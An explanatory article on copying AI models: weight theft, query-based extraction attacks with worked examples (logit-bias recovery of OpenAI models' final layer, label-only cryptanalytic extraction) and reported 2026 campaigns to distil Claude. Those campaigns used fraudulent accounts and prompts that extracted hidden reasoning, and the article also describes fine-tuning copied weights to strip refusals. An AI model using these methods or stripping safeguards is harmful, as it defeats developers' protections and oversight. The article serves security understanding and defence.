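# AI model theft: how deployed models are copied, what copying costs their developers, and how copies are altered

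## What a trained model is and how it can be copied

"AI model theft" commonly refers to copying a trained artificial intelligence model without the permission of the company that built it. An intruder or a disloyal employee may take the file that holds the model, which few people hesitate to call theft. A customer may instead ask a commercial chatbot millions of questions and train a rival product on the answers. It is an open question whether that is theft, a breach of contract or ordinary competition, so "copying" is the safer word for it.

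Copying a trained model is attractive because the finished product is a file, which costs far less to duplicate than to make. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

### What training produces

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a big file and a short program. The file holds the weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that determine what the model does. The weights start out random. The training software feeds in text, compares the model's guess at the next token (a word or part of a word) with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the guess would have been better. After a very large number of these adjustments, the developer stops training and saves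 the weights.

The program uses the weights to process a user's text. It turns the text into numbers, passes them through the model's layers by multiplication and addition, and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. It then converts the logits into probabilities with a standard formula, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This takes little code. *microgpt*, by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, trains and runs a small language model in 200 lines of Python, and Karpathy remarks that "everything else is just efficiency".

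The size of the file is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. One trillion weights at one byte each take up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Llama 70B, a smaller model from Meta, has 70 billion weights of two bytes each and so fills 140 gigabytes, an example that the software developer Simon Willison (2023) takes from a lecture of Karpathy's. Developers can shrink a file by storing each weight less precisely. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. The version that Moonshot released in July 2026 takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026), or about four and a half bits per weight.

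A trained model's file is portable, meaning that any machine with enough memory can run it using software that follows the same architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers). The scores it computes will be the same on each machine, apart from small rounding differences. The download page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, a successor to K3 of the same size, gives a few lines of instructions for loading the model with standard software.

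Someone who steals a frontier model still has to own or rent a lot of hardware to run it. For K3, Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*. RAND names only two things a thief needs besides the weights. One is the computing power to run them, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens in 2024. The other is the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The thief doesn't need the training data, the research or the computing power that went into training, because the weights already contain their results.

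### Three ways of deploying a model

How a developer puts a model into customers' hands decides what a copier can reach.

Most of the leading commercial models are offered through an API, or query interface, which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes such services as typically charging by the query and revealing neither the architecture nor the parameters. Some interfaces return probabilities or logits along with the answer. These give a copier much more information than the answer alone, since they show how close every rejected alternative came to being chosen. The weights stay on the developer's servers, but RAND points out that the need to keep those servers reachable online at all hours limits how far a company can isolate them.

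Other models run on a customer's own device or server. A phone may need to recognise speech without a connection, and a hospital may refuse to send patient records to an outside company. The model file is then on hardware the developer doesn't control. The developer can encrypt the file, but the processor ordinarily has to work with the decrypted numbers. Someone with physical access to the device, unlike a remote customer, can also try to copy the model by measuring the chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions, which vary with the calculation it performs. *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) notes that most published work using these signals to attack neural networks in devices aims to extract the model.

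A developer may also release a model as open-weight, publishing its weights for anyone to download. This permanently exposes everything in the file, and RAND observes that guarding particular copies no longer has any value. The developer can still set terms of use through a licence. According to Willison, Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, an earlier model, required any company whose product built on the model had more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name.

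### Three results of copying

A copier can end up with the same weights, weights reconstructed from the model's answers, or a different model that imitates the original's behaviour. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two measures needed to compare these copies. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer, and task accuracy is the share on which the copy gives the right answer.

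Fidelity and accuracy can differ when the original model makes mistakes. Suppose the original labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. A copy that repeats all 1,000 labels, errors included, has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%. A copy that labels 950 correctly is more accurate, but it must disagree with the original on at least 50 photographs, so its fidelity cannot exceed 95%. Jagielski and colleagues worked with image classifiers, where it is obvious whether two answers are the same. Two chatbot replies can differ in every word and still agree in substance, so any figure for a chatbot copy's fidelity depends on how the replies are compared.

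A duplicate of a model's weights file behaves the same as the original on every input. To make one, the copier has to get the file by breaking into a system that stores it, going through an insider, or extracting it from a device.

A copier who sees only a model's inputs and outputs can try to work backwards to its weights. Jagielski and colleagues show that nobody can recover the exact weights of many common networks this way. Their simplest argument uses a single unit, which computes z, a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The unit then applies a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight v. Multiplying the incoming weights and the constant by any positive number c changes z to cz. Because ReLU(cz) equals c × ReLU(z), dividing v by c keeps the output at v × ReLU(z). Different weights therefore produce identical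 outputs, and no query can reveal which weights the original model has.

A copier who sees only a model's answers can therefore achieve at most functional equivalence, meaning a network that gives the same output as the original for every possible input. Even this can take an impractical number of queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct worst-case networks with two layers, each at most 3k units wide, that take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where p is the number of values each input can take. For image pixels p is 256, so with k = 10 a network just 30 units wide could require about 10^24 queries. The same researchers recovered functionally equivalent weights from ordinary two-layer networks, given outputs at very high numerical precision, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) extended the approach to deeper networks. In *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks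 and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) judge complete recovery impractical for commercial-size models with billions of parameters, though a copier can obtain parts of them.

A copier who doesn't have the original model's weights can use distillation, which trains a separate model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the original, the teacher. In classic distillation, the student trains on the teacher's probabilities, which are often flattened first to make them more even. For example, if the teacher rates a picture 90% dog, 9% wolf and 1% cat, taking the square root of each figure and rescaling the results to add up to 100% gives roughly 70%, 22% and 7%. The student then learns that this dog looks somewhat like a wolf, which it could not learn from the label "dog" alone.

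An outsider using an API often receives only text and trains the student on that. Zhao and colleagues divide the work into three phases. The copier writes prompts that draw out the abilities it wants, collects the teacher's replies, and then adjusts the student's weights to minimize the average difference between the two models' replies. The copier often starts with an existing model as the student and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples.

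A copier can use the original model's answers in place of expensive data. In one of the experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, the original was an image classifier whose owner had trained it on a billion private, labelled images. The copiers used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images without their labels, and had the original supply the labels. This method works well for accuracy but much less well for fidelity, because the copy learns only from the inputs the copier submitted and can behave differently from the original on others. Theory also suggests that fidelity is hard to achieve, since for deep networks with random weights, the number of examples that the usual training methods need grows exponentially with depth. Real models do not have random weights, so this result sets no firm limit for them.

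Distillation is also a routine and lawful tool. A developer that has trained a very large model can, without anyone's permission, use its outputs to train a smaller one that costs less to run. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory from the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese firms of "malicious" distillation but describes the technique itself as legitimate and useful. The agencies object to unauthorised distillation, in which the copier breaks the teacher model's terms of use or gets round its access limits.

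| Result | Fidelity | What the copier needs | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same weights | Complete | Access to the file, the architecture, hardware to run it | Control over who runs the model and for what |
| Reconstructed weights | Near complete for small networks, partial at best for large language models | Precise numerical outputs and carefully chosen queries | The secrecy of whatever the copier recovers |
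| An imitating student | Partial, and best on tasks close to the copier's questions | Query access, a model to start from, hardware for training | Some of its technical lead and possibly customers, but not the file |

### Who copies models, and why

The likely copiers are competitors, insiders, criminals and states, and their means differ enormously. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reproduces a five-step scale that RAND devised to rank attackers by resources. The lowest step is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the second is a lone professional with several weeks and up to $10,000. The third is a team of about ten experienced people with several months and up to $1 million, which includes the more capable criminal gangs and industrial spies. RAND puts insiders on this step too. They have far less money and expertise, but they start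 with access, and defending against them takes a comparable investment. The top two steps are state operations, one with a hundred specialists, a year and $10 million, and the other with a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. A competitor that distils a model doesn't need to break in, and may at first look like any other paying customer.

The most obvious motive for copying a model is to save the cost of training one, and it applies mainly to competitors. They want a product that performs well, so accuracy matters more to them than fidelity, and they have no commercial reason to reproduce another company's errors. A student model is often enough for them. Other copiers want to avoid the developer's fees. With a working copy, they pay for hardware and electricity instead of paying for each query, and they can sell access to others. RAND's *Model Extraction*, a short security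 guide, lists imitation products and other ways of making money from the model among the uses of a copy.

Somebody who plans to attack the original has different requirements, and fidelity matters a great deal. The guide compares a copied model to a training range, where attackers can look for weaknesses before attacking the real target. Jagielski and colleagues explain that an input designed to fool the copy is more likely to fool the original if the two make the same mistakes. A close copy, they add, also helps an attacker work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

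A copier may also want to escape the developer's limits. Commercial models come with safeguards against harmful use, including trained refusals, filters and monitoring. The filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they are not copied with the weights. The refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further to remove them. A criminal or a hostile state may value an unrestricted model more than the money saved by copying. The original weights suit this purpose better than any other kind of copy because they retain the model's full abilities.

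The recorded cases give evidence about how people copy models in practice, what copying costs the developers, and what happens when someone changes a copy.

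## Recovering a model's parameters by asking it questions

A model computes every answer from its weights, so each answer carries some information about them. If the model is simple enough, a copier can treat the answers as equations and solve for the weights.

### Solving for a simple model

By 2016, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML offered services that trained a model on a customer's data and ran it for anyone the customer allowed to query it. With each predicted label, all four services returned a confidence value, a probability with many decimal places. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used these values to copy the models.

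The simplest target was logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The model multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z). Anyone who sees p can compute z = ln(p/(1 − p)). Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the d weights and the constant, and d + 1 queries on random inputs are almost always enough to solve for them.

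Suppose a model has two inputs, secret weights of 2 and −1, and a secret constant of 0.5. The copier submits (0, 0) and receives 0.6225, which converts to z = 0.5. Both inputs are zero, so this is the constant. The input (1, 0) returns 0.9241, or z = 2.5, and subtracting the constant gives a first weight of 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.3775, or z = −0.5, so the second weight is −1. The copier has now recovered the whole model with three queries.

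On Amazon's service, the researchers copied one logistic regression with 650 queries in 70 seconds and another with 1,485 queries in about two and a half minutes. BigML's models were decision trees, which sort each input through a series of tests until it reaches an end point. Solving equations doesn't work on a tree, so the researchers used the confidence value instead. This value depends on the training examples that reached the same end point, so it nearly identifies the path the input took. By varying the inputs and noting when the value changed, the researchers worked out the tests, using 1,150 queries for one tree and 4,013 for another. At BigML's prices of $0.10 to $5 per 1,000 queries, the larger tree would have cost about $20 at most to copy.

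All four copies agreed with the originals on every input the researchers tried. The researchers had trained the originals themselves, on public data in their own accounts, but they queried them through the same interfaces that paying customers used.

Developers can make copying harder by returning only the label and hiding the confidence value. When Tramèr and colleagues tested this defence, they needed up to 100 times as many queries but still produced copies that matched their targets on more than 99% of possible inputs. The extra queries would deter some copiers but not a determined one, because queries were cheap.

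### One layer of a commercial language model

Nobody has solved for all the weights of a large language model this way, but the model's last step is simple enough to attack. By then the model has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row of h weights for each token in the vocabulary, to produce the logits. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) recovered this matrix from models OpenAI was selling.

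The attack works because h, the model's width, is much smaller than the vocabulary. Meta's LLaMA models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Every answer is a list of 32,000 logits computed from only a few thousand numbers, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

A toy model with a vocabulary of five words and a width of 2 shows the effect. Suppose three prompts, A, B and C, produce the hidden states (3, 1), (1, 2) and (2, −1). The copier sees only the logits in the last three columns.

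| Word | Row of W (secret) | Logit, prompt A | Logit, prompt B | Logit, prompt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, −1) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | (−1, 1) | −2 | 1 | −3 |

Every logit for prompt C equals the logit for A minus the logit for B. The column for any further prompt would also be a combination of the columns for A and B, since two numbers determine the whole column. A copier who finds that two columns are enough to build all the others learns that the model's width is 2.

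With thousands of columns, the standard way to count the independent ones is the singular value decomposition. It finds the separate directions in which the columns vary and gives each direction a singular value, which measures the amount of variation. For the toy model the singular values are about 9.5, 4.5 and 0. Two of them are not zero, so the width is 2. Real models round their numbers, which turns the zeros into very small values. Carlini and colleagues therefore sorted the singular values and looked for one that was many times larger than the next.

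They first tried this on six open-weight models, whose widths they could check. For Pythia-1.4B, which has a width of 2,048, the number of sizeable singular values rose with each new prompt until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. The method's estimate was within one of the true width for five of the six models. For GPT-2 Small it gave 757 instead of 768, and they found that the model uses only 757 dimensions.

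The same answers also reveal most of W. In the toy model, the copier can keep columns A and B as a two-column matrix, in which word 1 has the row (3, 1) and word 4 has the row (5, 0). This matrix equals W multiplied by a 2-by-2 matrix G, made up of the two hidden states that the copier never saw. The multiplication preserves relations between words, so the row for word 3 is the sum of the rows for words 1 and 2 in both W and the copy. With real models, the researchers took the copied matrix from the singular value decomposition, which is more precise.

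The copier cannot work out G, because multiplying W by G and adjusting the rest of the model to multiply the hidden state by the inverse of G would leave every logit the same. The copier therefore recovers W only up to multiplication by an unknown h-by-h matrix.

### Getting the logits out of the interface

No commercial service that Carlini and colleagues knew of returned all the logits. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. It also had a setting called logit bias, which let customers add a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 chosen tokens before the model computed the probabilities. Developers use this setting to steer a model towards or away from certain words. An attacker could combine the two features to reconstruct all the logits.

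A token's log probability is its logit minus an amount that is the same for every token in that answer, so the difference between two tokens' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits. The copier picks the most likely token as a reference, adds a large bias to four other tokens so that they enter the top five, and reads all five log probabilities. Subtracting the bias gives the original logit gap between each of the four tokens and the reference.

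For prompt A in the toy model, the reference is word 4, with a logit of 5. A bias of 10 raises word 5's logit from −2 to 8, so its log probability is 3 higher than word 4's. Subtracting the bias leaves −7, the true difference between the two words' logits. The copier repeats this with four new tokens at a time. Covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding only the width takes fewer queries, because the copier needs logits for only slightly more than h tokens.

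With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tried the method on five of its models.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

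OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. For ada and babbage, the recovered matrices were nearly identical to the real ones once the researchers allowed for G. They did not extract W from the other three models, and they deleted the data afterwards.

This was the first time anyone had extracted exact information about a commercial language model's weights through its API, but the layer is only a small part of the model. In LLaMA 7B, W has 32,000 rows of 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million weights, roughly 2% of the model's 7 billion. Even within this layer, nearly 17 million numbers remain undetermined because G is unknown. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer, although a model's width gives a clue to its total size.

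### How far restricting the answers helps

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers say only that these changes resemble the defences they propose. The proposed defences include removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of banned tokens, and refusing any request that combines it with log probabilities. A company can also add noise to the logits, or pad W with extra columns that make the model look wider than it is. When the researchers padded GPT-2 Small this way, it appeared to have a width of 1,024.

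Even when the probabilities are hidden, a copier who can set the logit bias can recover logits by raising an unlikely token's bias until the model outputs that token. The smallest bias that works is the gap between that token's logit and the top one. A refined version of this search took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times the quarter of a query needed with the top five log probabilities. Removing logit bias is a much stronger defence, since every version of the attack depends on it. Carlini and colleagues warn that other settings, such as the one that controls how randomly a model picks its next token, might also leak logits.

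Results for small networks also suggest that shortening the list of probabilities does little to prevent copying. In *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) recovered the weights of small classifiers from the probabilities of the top few labels, and the number of labels in the list made no significant difference. They assumed that the copier knew the network's architecture, could submit any numbers as input, and received answers computed with 64-bit precision.

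### Networks that return only a label

Some interfaces return only an answer, such as "dog" or "cat", without scores. Cryptographers have studied whether a copier can recover a complete network from such answers alone, because the problem resembles finding a cipher's secret key by feeding it chosen inputs. Most of their work deals with networks of ReLU units, which output zero whenever the weighted sum of their inputs is negative.

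The basic method is simplest when the copier can see the model's scores. The network's output changes in a straight line as the input changes, until a unit switches between zero and positive and the slope jumps. Take a unit in the first layer with incoming weights of 2 and −1, whose output the network multiplies by 3. The unit adds nothing to the slope while it is off, but once on it adds 6 in the direction of the first input and −3 in the direction of the second. A copier who measures the slopes on both sides finds a jump of (6, −3), which is proportional to the weights. The same jump would occur if a unit with weights (−2, 1) switched off, so the copier has to find the sign separately. After recovering every unit in the layer, the copier repeats the procedure on the next.

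A copier who sees only labels starts with two inputs that get different labels and keeps halving the distance between them until they lie almost on the boundary where the label changes. The boundary bends where a unit switches and is flat everywhere else. A bend contains less information than a jump in the scores because labels don't reveal how steep the slopes are, and one bend usually isn't enough to determine a unit's weights. The copier has to collect many bends and work out which ones belong to the same unit.

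*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) presented the first label-only method whose running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the network. But its tests on trained networks were not realistic attacks, because the software computed the boundary's direction from the network's own weights and used the network's internal values to detect when a unit switched.

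Ito, Miura and Todo disputed the claim about running time in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025). One difficulty is that a unit that is always on never causes a bend. They proposed recovering the missing weights from bends caused by units in the next layer.

*End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers, reports a complete attack with no inside access. It copied networks trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. The attack was possible because it found the signs by reusing bends already collected, with no extra queries. The networks were tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 units each. The copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs, which were random numbers rather than pictures.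 The attack also assumed a known architecture, unrestricted inputs and high-precision arithmetic.

Larger networks can take billions of queries to copy. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) attacked a digit classifier with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 units. The first hidden layer, which has 4,160 parameters, took about 21 million queries, or roughly 5,000 per parameter. The second took 1.8 billion, and 4.9 billion queries recovered only 26 of the 64 units in the third. These figures cover the weights without their signs. For a network with 3,072 inputs and hidden layers of 256 units, the researchers used inside access to find the bends.

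Their main advance was to reduce computing time. They estimated that the 2024 method would have taken about two months to sort the bends for the second layer of the smaller network, while their entire attack on that layer took just over four hours. They also recovered the image-processing layers of LeNet-5, a small classifier, in under 13 hours with about 2.1 billion queries.

Most of these attacks assume the copier knows the model's architecture, which a company would normally keep secret. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed this assumption for convolutional networks, a common type of image classifier in which each unit takes input from only a small patch of the picture. The weights a copier recovers for such a unit are zero outside its patch, so their pattern reveals the patch size and the spacing between patches.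 Liu and colleagues identified the architecture of every network they tested, whether it returned scores or labels.

High agreement between a copy and the original is weak evidence that the copier has found the right weights. In *Extraction meets Distillation*, Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026) recovered parts of networks with inside access, then trained the copies on the originals' labels. When they withheld the original weights from the step that finds the signs, more signs were wrong, but the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals because the later training compensated for the errors. On two networks that classify colour photographs, the copies agreed with the originals only 56% and 58% of the time, even with the inside access.

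### Recovering part of a transformer

Language models are transformers, which consist of many stacked blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. Until 2026, attacks on transformers' internal weights lagged well behind attacks on ReLU networks.

Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, recovered the working parameters of an entire transformer block. The largest block had 1.05 million parameters and took 268,088 queries, about one for every four parameters. Label-only attacks take thousands of queries per parameter, but each query in this attack returned a vector of 256 numbers instead of a label, so the copier received about 65 numbers for each parameter recovered. The attack succeeded in all 72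 runs, and the copy's outputs were within 1% of the original's even when the original used a coarse 16-bit number format.

Zheng and colleagues assumed far more access than a customer gets. Their copier could feed any vectors directly into the block and read the vector that came out. The block also lacked the usual information about token order, and its weights were random instead of trained.

In *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*, Hasan and Vassilev (2026) worked with small, trained transformers that classify images. These use smooth functions in place of ReLU, so there are no sudden jumps in slope to look for. They instead measured how the slope gradually changes, and used 8,193 queries to one feed-forward part to closely approximate the direction of most of its incoming weights. They then estimated the rest of that part from further queries and replaced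 the original with their copy. The classifier gave the same top answer as before more than 92% of the time.

Hasan and Vassilev also assumed direct access to the inside of the model, but their tests of defences are still informative. Rounding the outputs or adding random noise greatly reduced what the attack recovered, but recovery returned almost to its earlier level when the researchers adjusted how much they changed the input. A company that tests such a defence against a fixed attack could easily overestimate how well it works.

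### Why nobody has recovered a whole language model

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues gave five reasons why the attacks on ReLU networks did not scale to commercial language models. Such models take tokens instead of continuous numbers, use activation functions other than ReLU, contain components such as attention that the attacks could not handle, are far larger, and return answers with limited precision. The work on transformer blocks has weakened three of these reasons. Zheng and colleagues handled attention and a modern smooth activation function together, at low precision.

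The restriction to tokens remains a serious obstacle. Nearly all of these methods depend on changing an input very slightly and measuring the effect. A language model's customer can only replace one token with another, and the model converts each token into a fixed vector that the customer never sees. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the customer can choose among 32,000 vectors at each position but cannot input any values between them.

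The customer also can't see the output of each block, because the vector that leaves one block goes into the next, and only what emerges after the last is visible. Zheng and colleagues describe a November 2026 attack by Lin and colleagues that does handle several blocks at once, but it works on small artificial models and needs the final internal vector for every token, computed with 128-bit precision. Depth also makes errors more damaging, since a mistake in one layer can ruin the recovery of the layers after it. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026), a theoretical study of how to recover attention weights, describes its setting as simplified and without immediate implications.

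Size may be less of a barrier than it appears. LLaMA 7B has more than 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest block that Zheng and colleagues recovered. If their rate of about a quarter of a query per parameter held at that scale, which nobody has shown, recovering the whole model would take around 1.8 billion queries. Carlini and colleagues estimated that recovering the last layer of gpt-3.5-turbo alone would take up to 400 million. But customers can't put vectors in and get vectors out, and a company can keep it that way by limiting its API to text.

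That protects the model's weights better than the developer's business, because distillation needs only the text that every customer receives. Carlini and colleagues left open whether recovering weights is a greater threat than distillation.

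## The campaigns to distil Claude, GPT and Gemini

American AI companies accuse Chinese competitors of distilling their models on an enormous scale, mostly through fake accounts. Only the American companies have records of who asked their models what, so nearly all the published figures come from them.

### The accusations

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a low-cost model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Soon afterwards, OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, The News reported. OpenAI had found accounts linked to DeepSeek employees that reached its models through third-party routers, which pass requests along and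 hide their origin. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* took the memo as a sign that OpenAI's attempts to block distillation had not worked.

Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini write out its full reasoning, which customers normally see only in summary. Google took the range of questions as a sign that someone wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It said it recognised the attack in real time.

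Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the first detailed counts on 23 February 2026. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. The White House made a similar accusation against China on 23 April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

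On 10 June Anthropic wrote to two senators about Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that develops the Qwen models. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reported that the letter described the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic. Anthropic said that almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts had made 28.8 million exchanges with Claude, each a prompt and its reply, between 22 April and 5 June.

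In their joint advisory of 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu) of distilling American models since at least late 2024. Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies, including two that the agencies had not named, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives Anthropic's counts, which are all minimums.

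| Company | February disclosure | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | | 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | | |
| Alibaba | | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu | | | 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | | | 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |

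The total usually given is 44.8 million exchanges. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the American think tank SCSP, uses this figure but notes that the counts for the four companies accused by June add up to 45.35 million. The difference comes from rounding. The three February counts total 16.55 million, which Anthropic described as "over 16 million", and adding Alibaba's 28.8 million to the rounded figure gives 44.8 million.

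Both totals leave out the September counts, which come to 189.9 million exchanges. Adding the February counts brings Anthropic's published figures to at least 206 million. This sum excludes the June figure for Alibaba because its period overlaps with that of the September count. Alibaba's traffic averaged 640,000 exchanges a day by the June letter's figures and about 1.6 million by the September report's. Either the campaign grew after 5 June, or Anthropic later traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

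### How the operations worked

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the accused companies used resellers called "transfer stations". A transfer station opens accounts under false identities, often with stolen payment cards, or uses API keys stolen from real customers. It then forwards its own customers' requests through these accounts, so that they seem to come from somewhere else. One network that Anthropic found ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated ones. Many people use transfer stations only to access a chatbot, and SCSP cautions that using one doesn't prove distillation.

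The American agencies say that some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which cost less than paying for each request. They say these companies' software also switched to another route automatically when a provider blocked the first.

Once they had access, the copiers sent large numbers of prompts aimed at a single skill, such as writing code, using software tools or analysing data. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Any analyst might write such a prompt, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

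The copiers particularly wanted Claude's written-out reasoning, often called its chain of thought. The final answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, from which a student model learns little, while the reasoning gives it every intermediate step to imitate. Developers therefore often hide the reasoning or show only a summary, and copiers look for ways around this. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine and write down the reasoning behind a finished answer. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's software added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude set out its reasoning before answering, and another company had Claude translate its earlier reasoning into other languages.

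Moonshot and DeepSeek also exploited the way Claude's API handled hidden reasoning. The API returned a coded reference instead of the reasoning, so that Claude could look up its earlier thinking later in the conversation. The two companies saved these references, started new conversations and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another company tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, and the company built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

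Some copiers used Claude as a grader in reinforcement learning. The student model attempts a task, Claude scores the attempt against a list of criteria, and the training software adjusts the student's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the student learns from its own answers, the training data need not contain any of Claude's wording.

Copiers also used Claude to clean data they already had. Zhipu made more than 3 million exchanges in ten days of June, mostly to clean reasoning it had already collected. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an analysis of the February disclosure, calls most distillation "rather benign" because it consists of processing and refining existing data. Counts of exchanges don't separate these uses, so they are a poor guide to how much a student model learned.

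The September report describes a method that is harder to spot because it uses real people's questions. Moonshot forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's replies as the work of its own Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek did much the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi answered its users with its own model but later replayed their saved sessions through Claude. These requests contained passwords, company documents and, in one case, surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu.

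SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that offered access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax did this to collect training data. Ordinary users' prompts are varied, so they lack the repetition that makes prompts written for distillation detectable.

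### Why one account looks ordinary

According to the June letter, the Alibaba campaign used 25,000 accounts to make 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days. That averages 1,152 exchanges per account, or only about 26 a day, which a programmer working with a chatbot could easily reach in a morning.

This average assumes that every account was active throughout. If each account lasted only nine days before Anthropic banned it, the rate would have been 128 a day, which is still unremarkable for a customer whose software sends requests automatically. The same calculation gives widely varying results for other campaigns.

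| Campaign | Days | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, forwarded customer requests | 10 | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 45 | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 26 |
| Zhipu, requests to clean extracted reasoning | 10 | 770,609 | 273 | 282 |
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 850 |

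At these average rates, a limit of 1,000 exchanges a day per account would not have stopped any of the campaigns. A much lower limit would hinder legitimate businesses.

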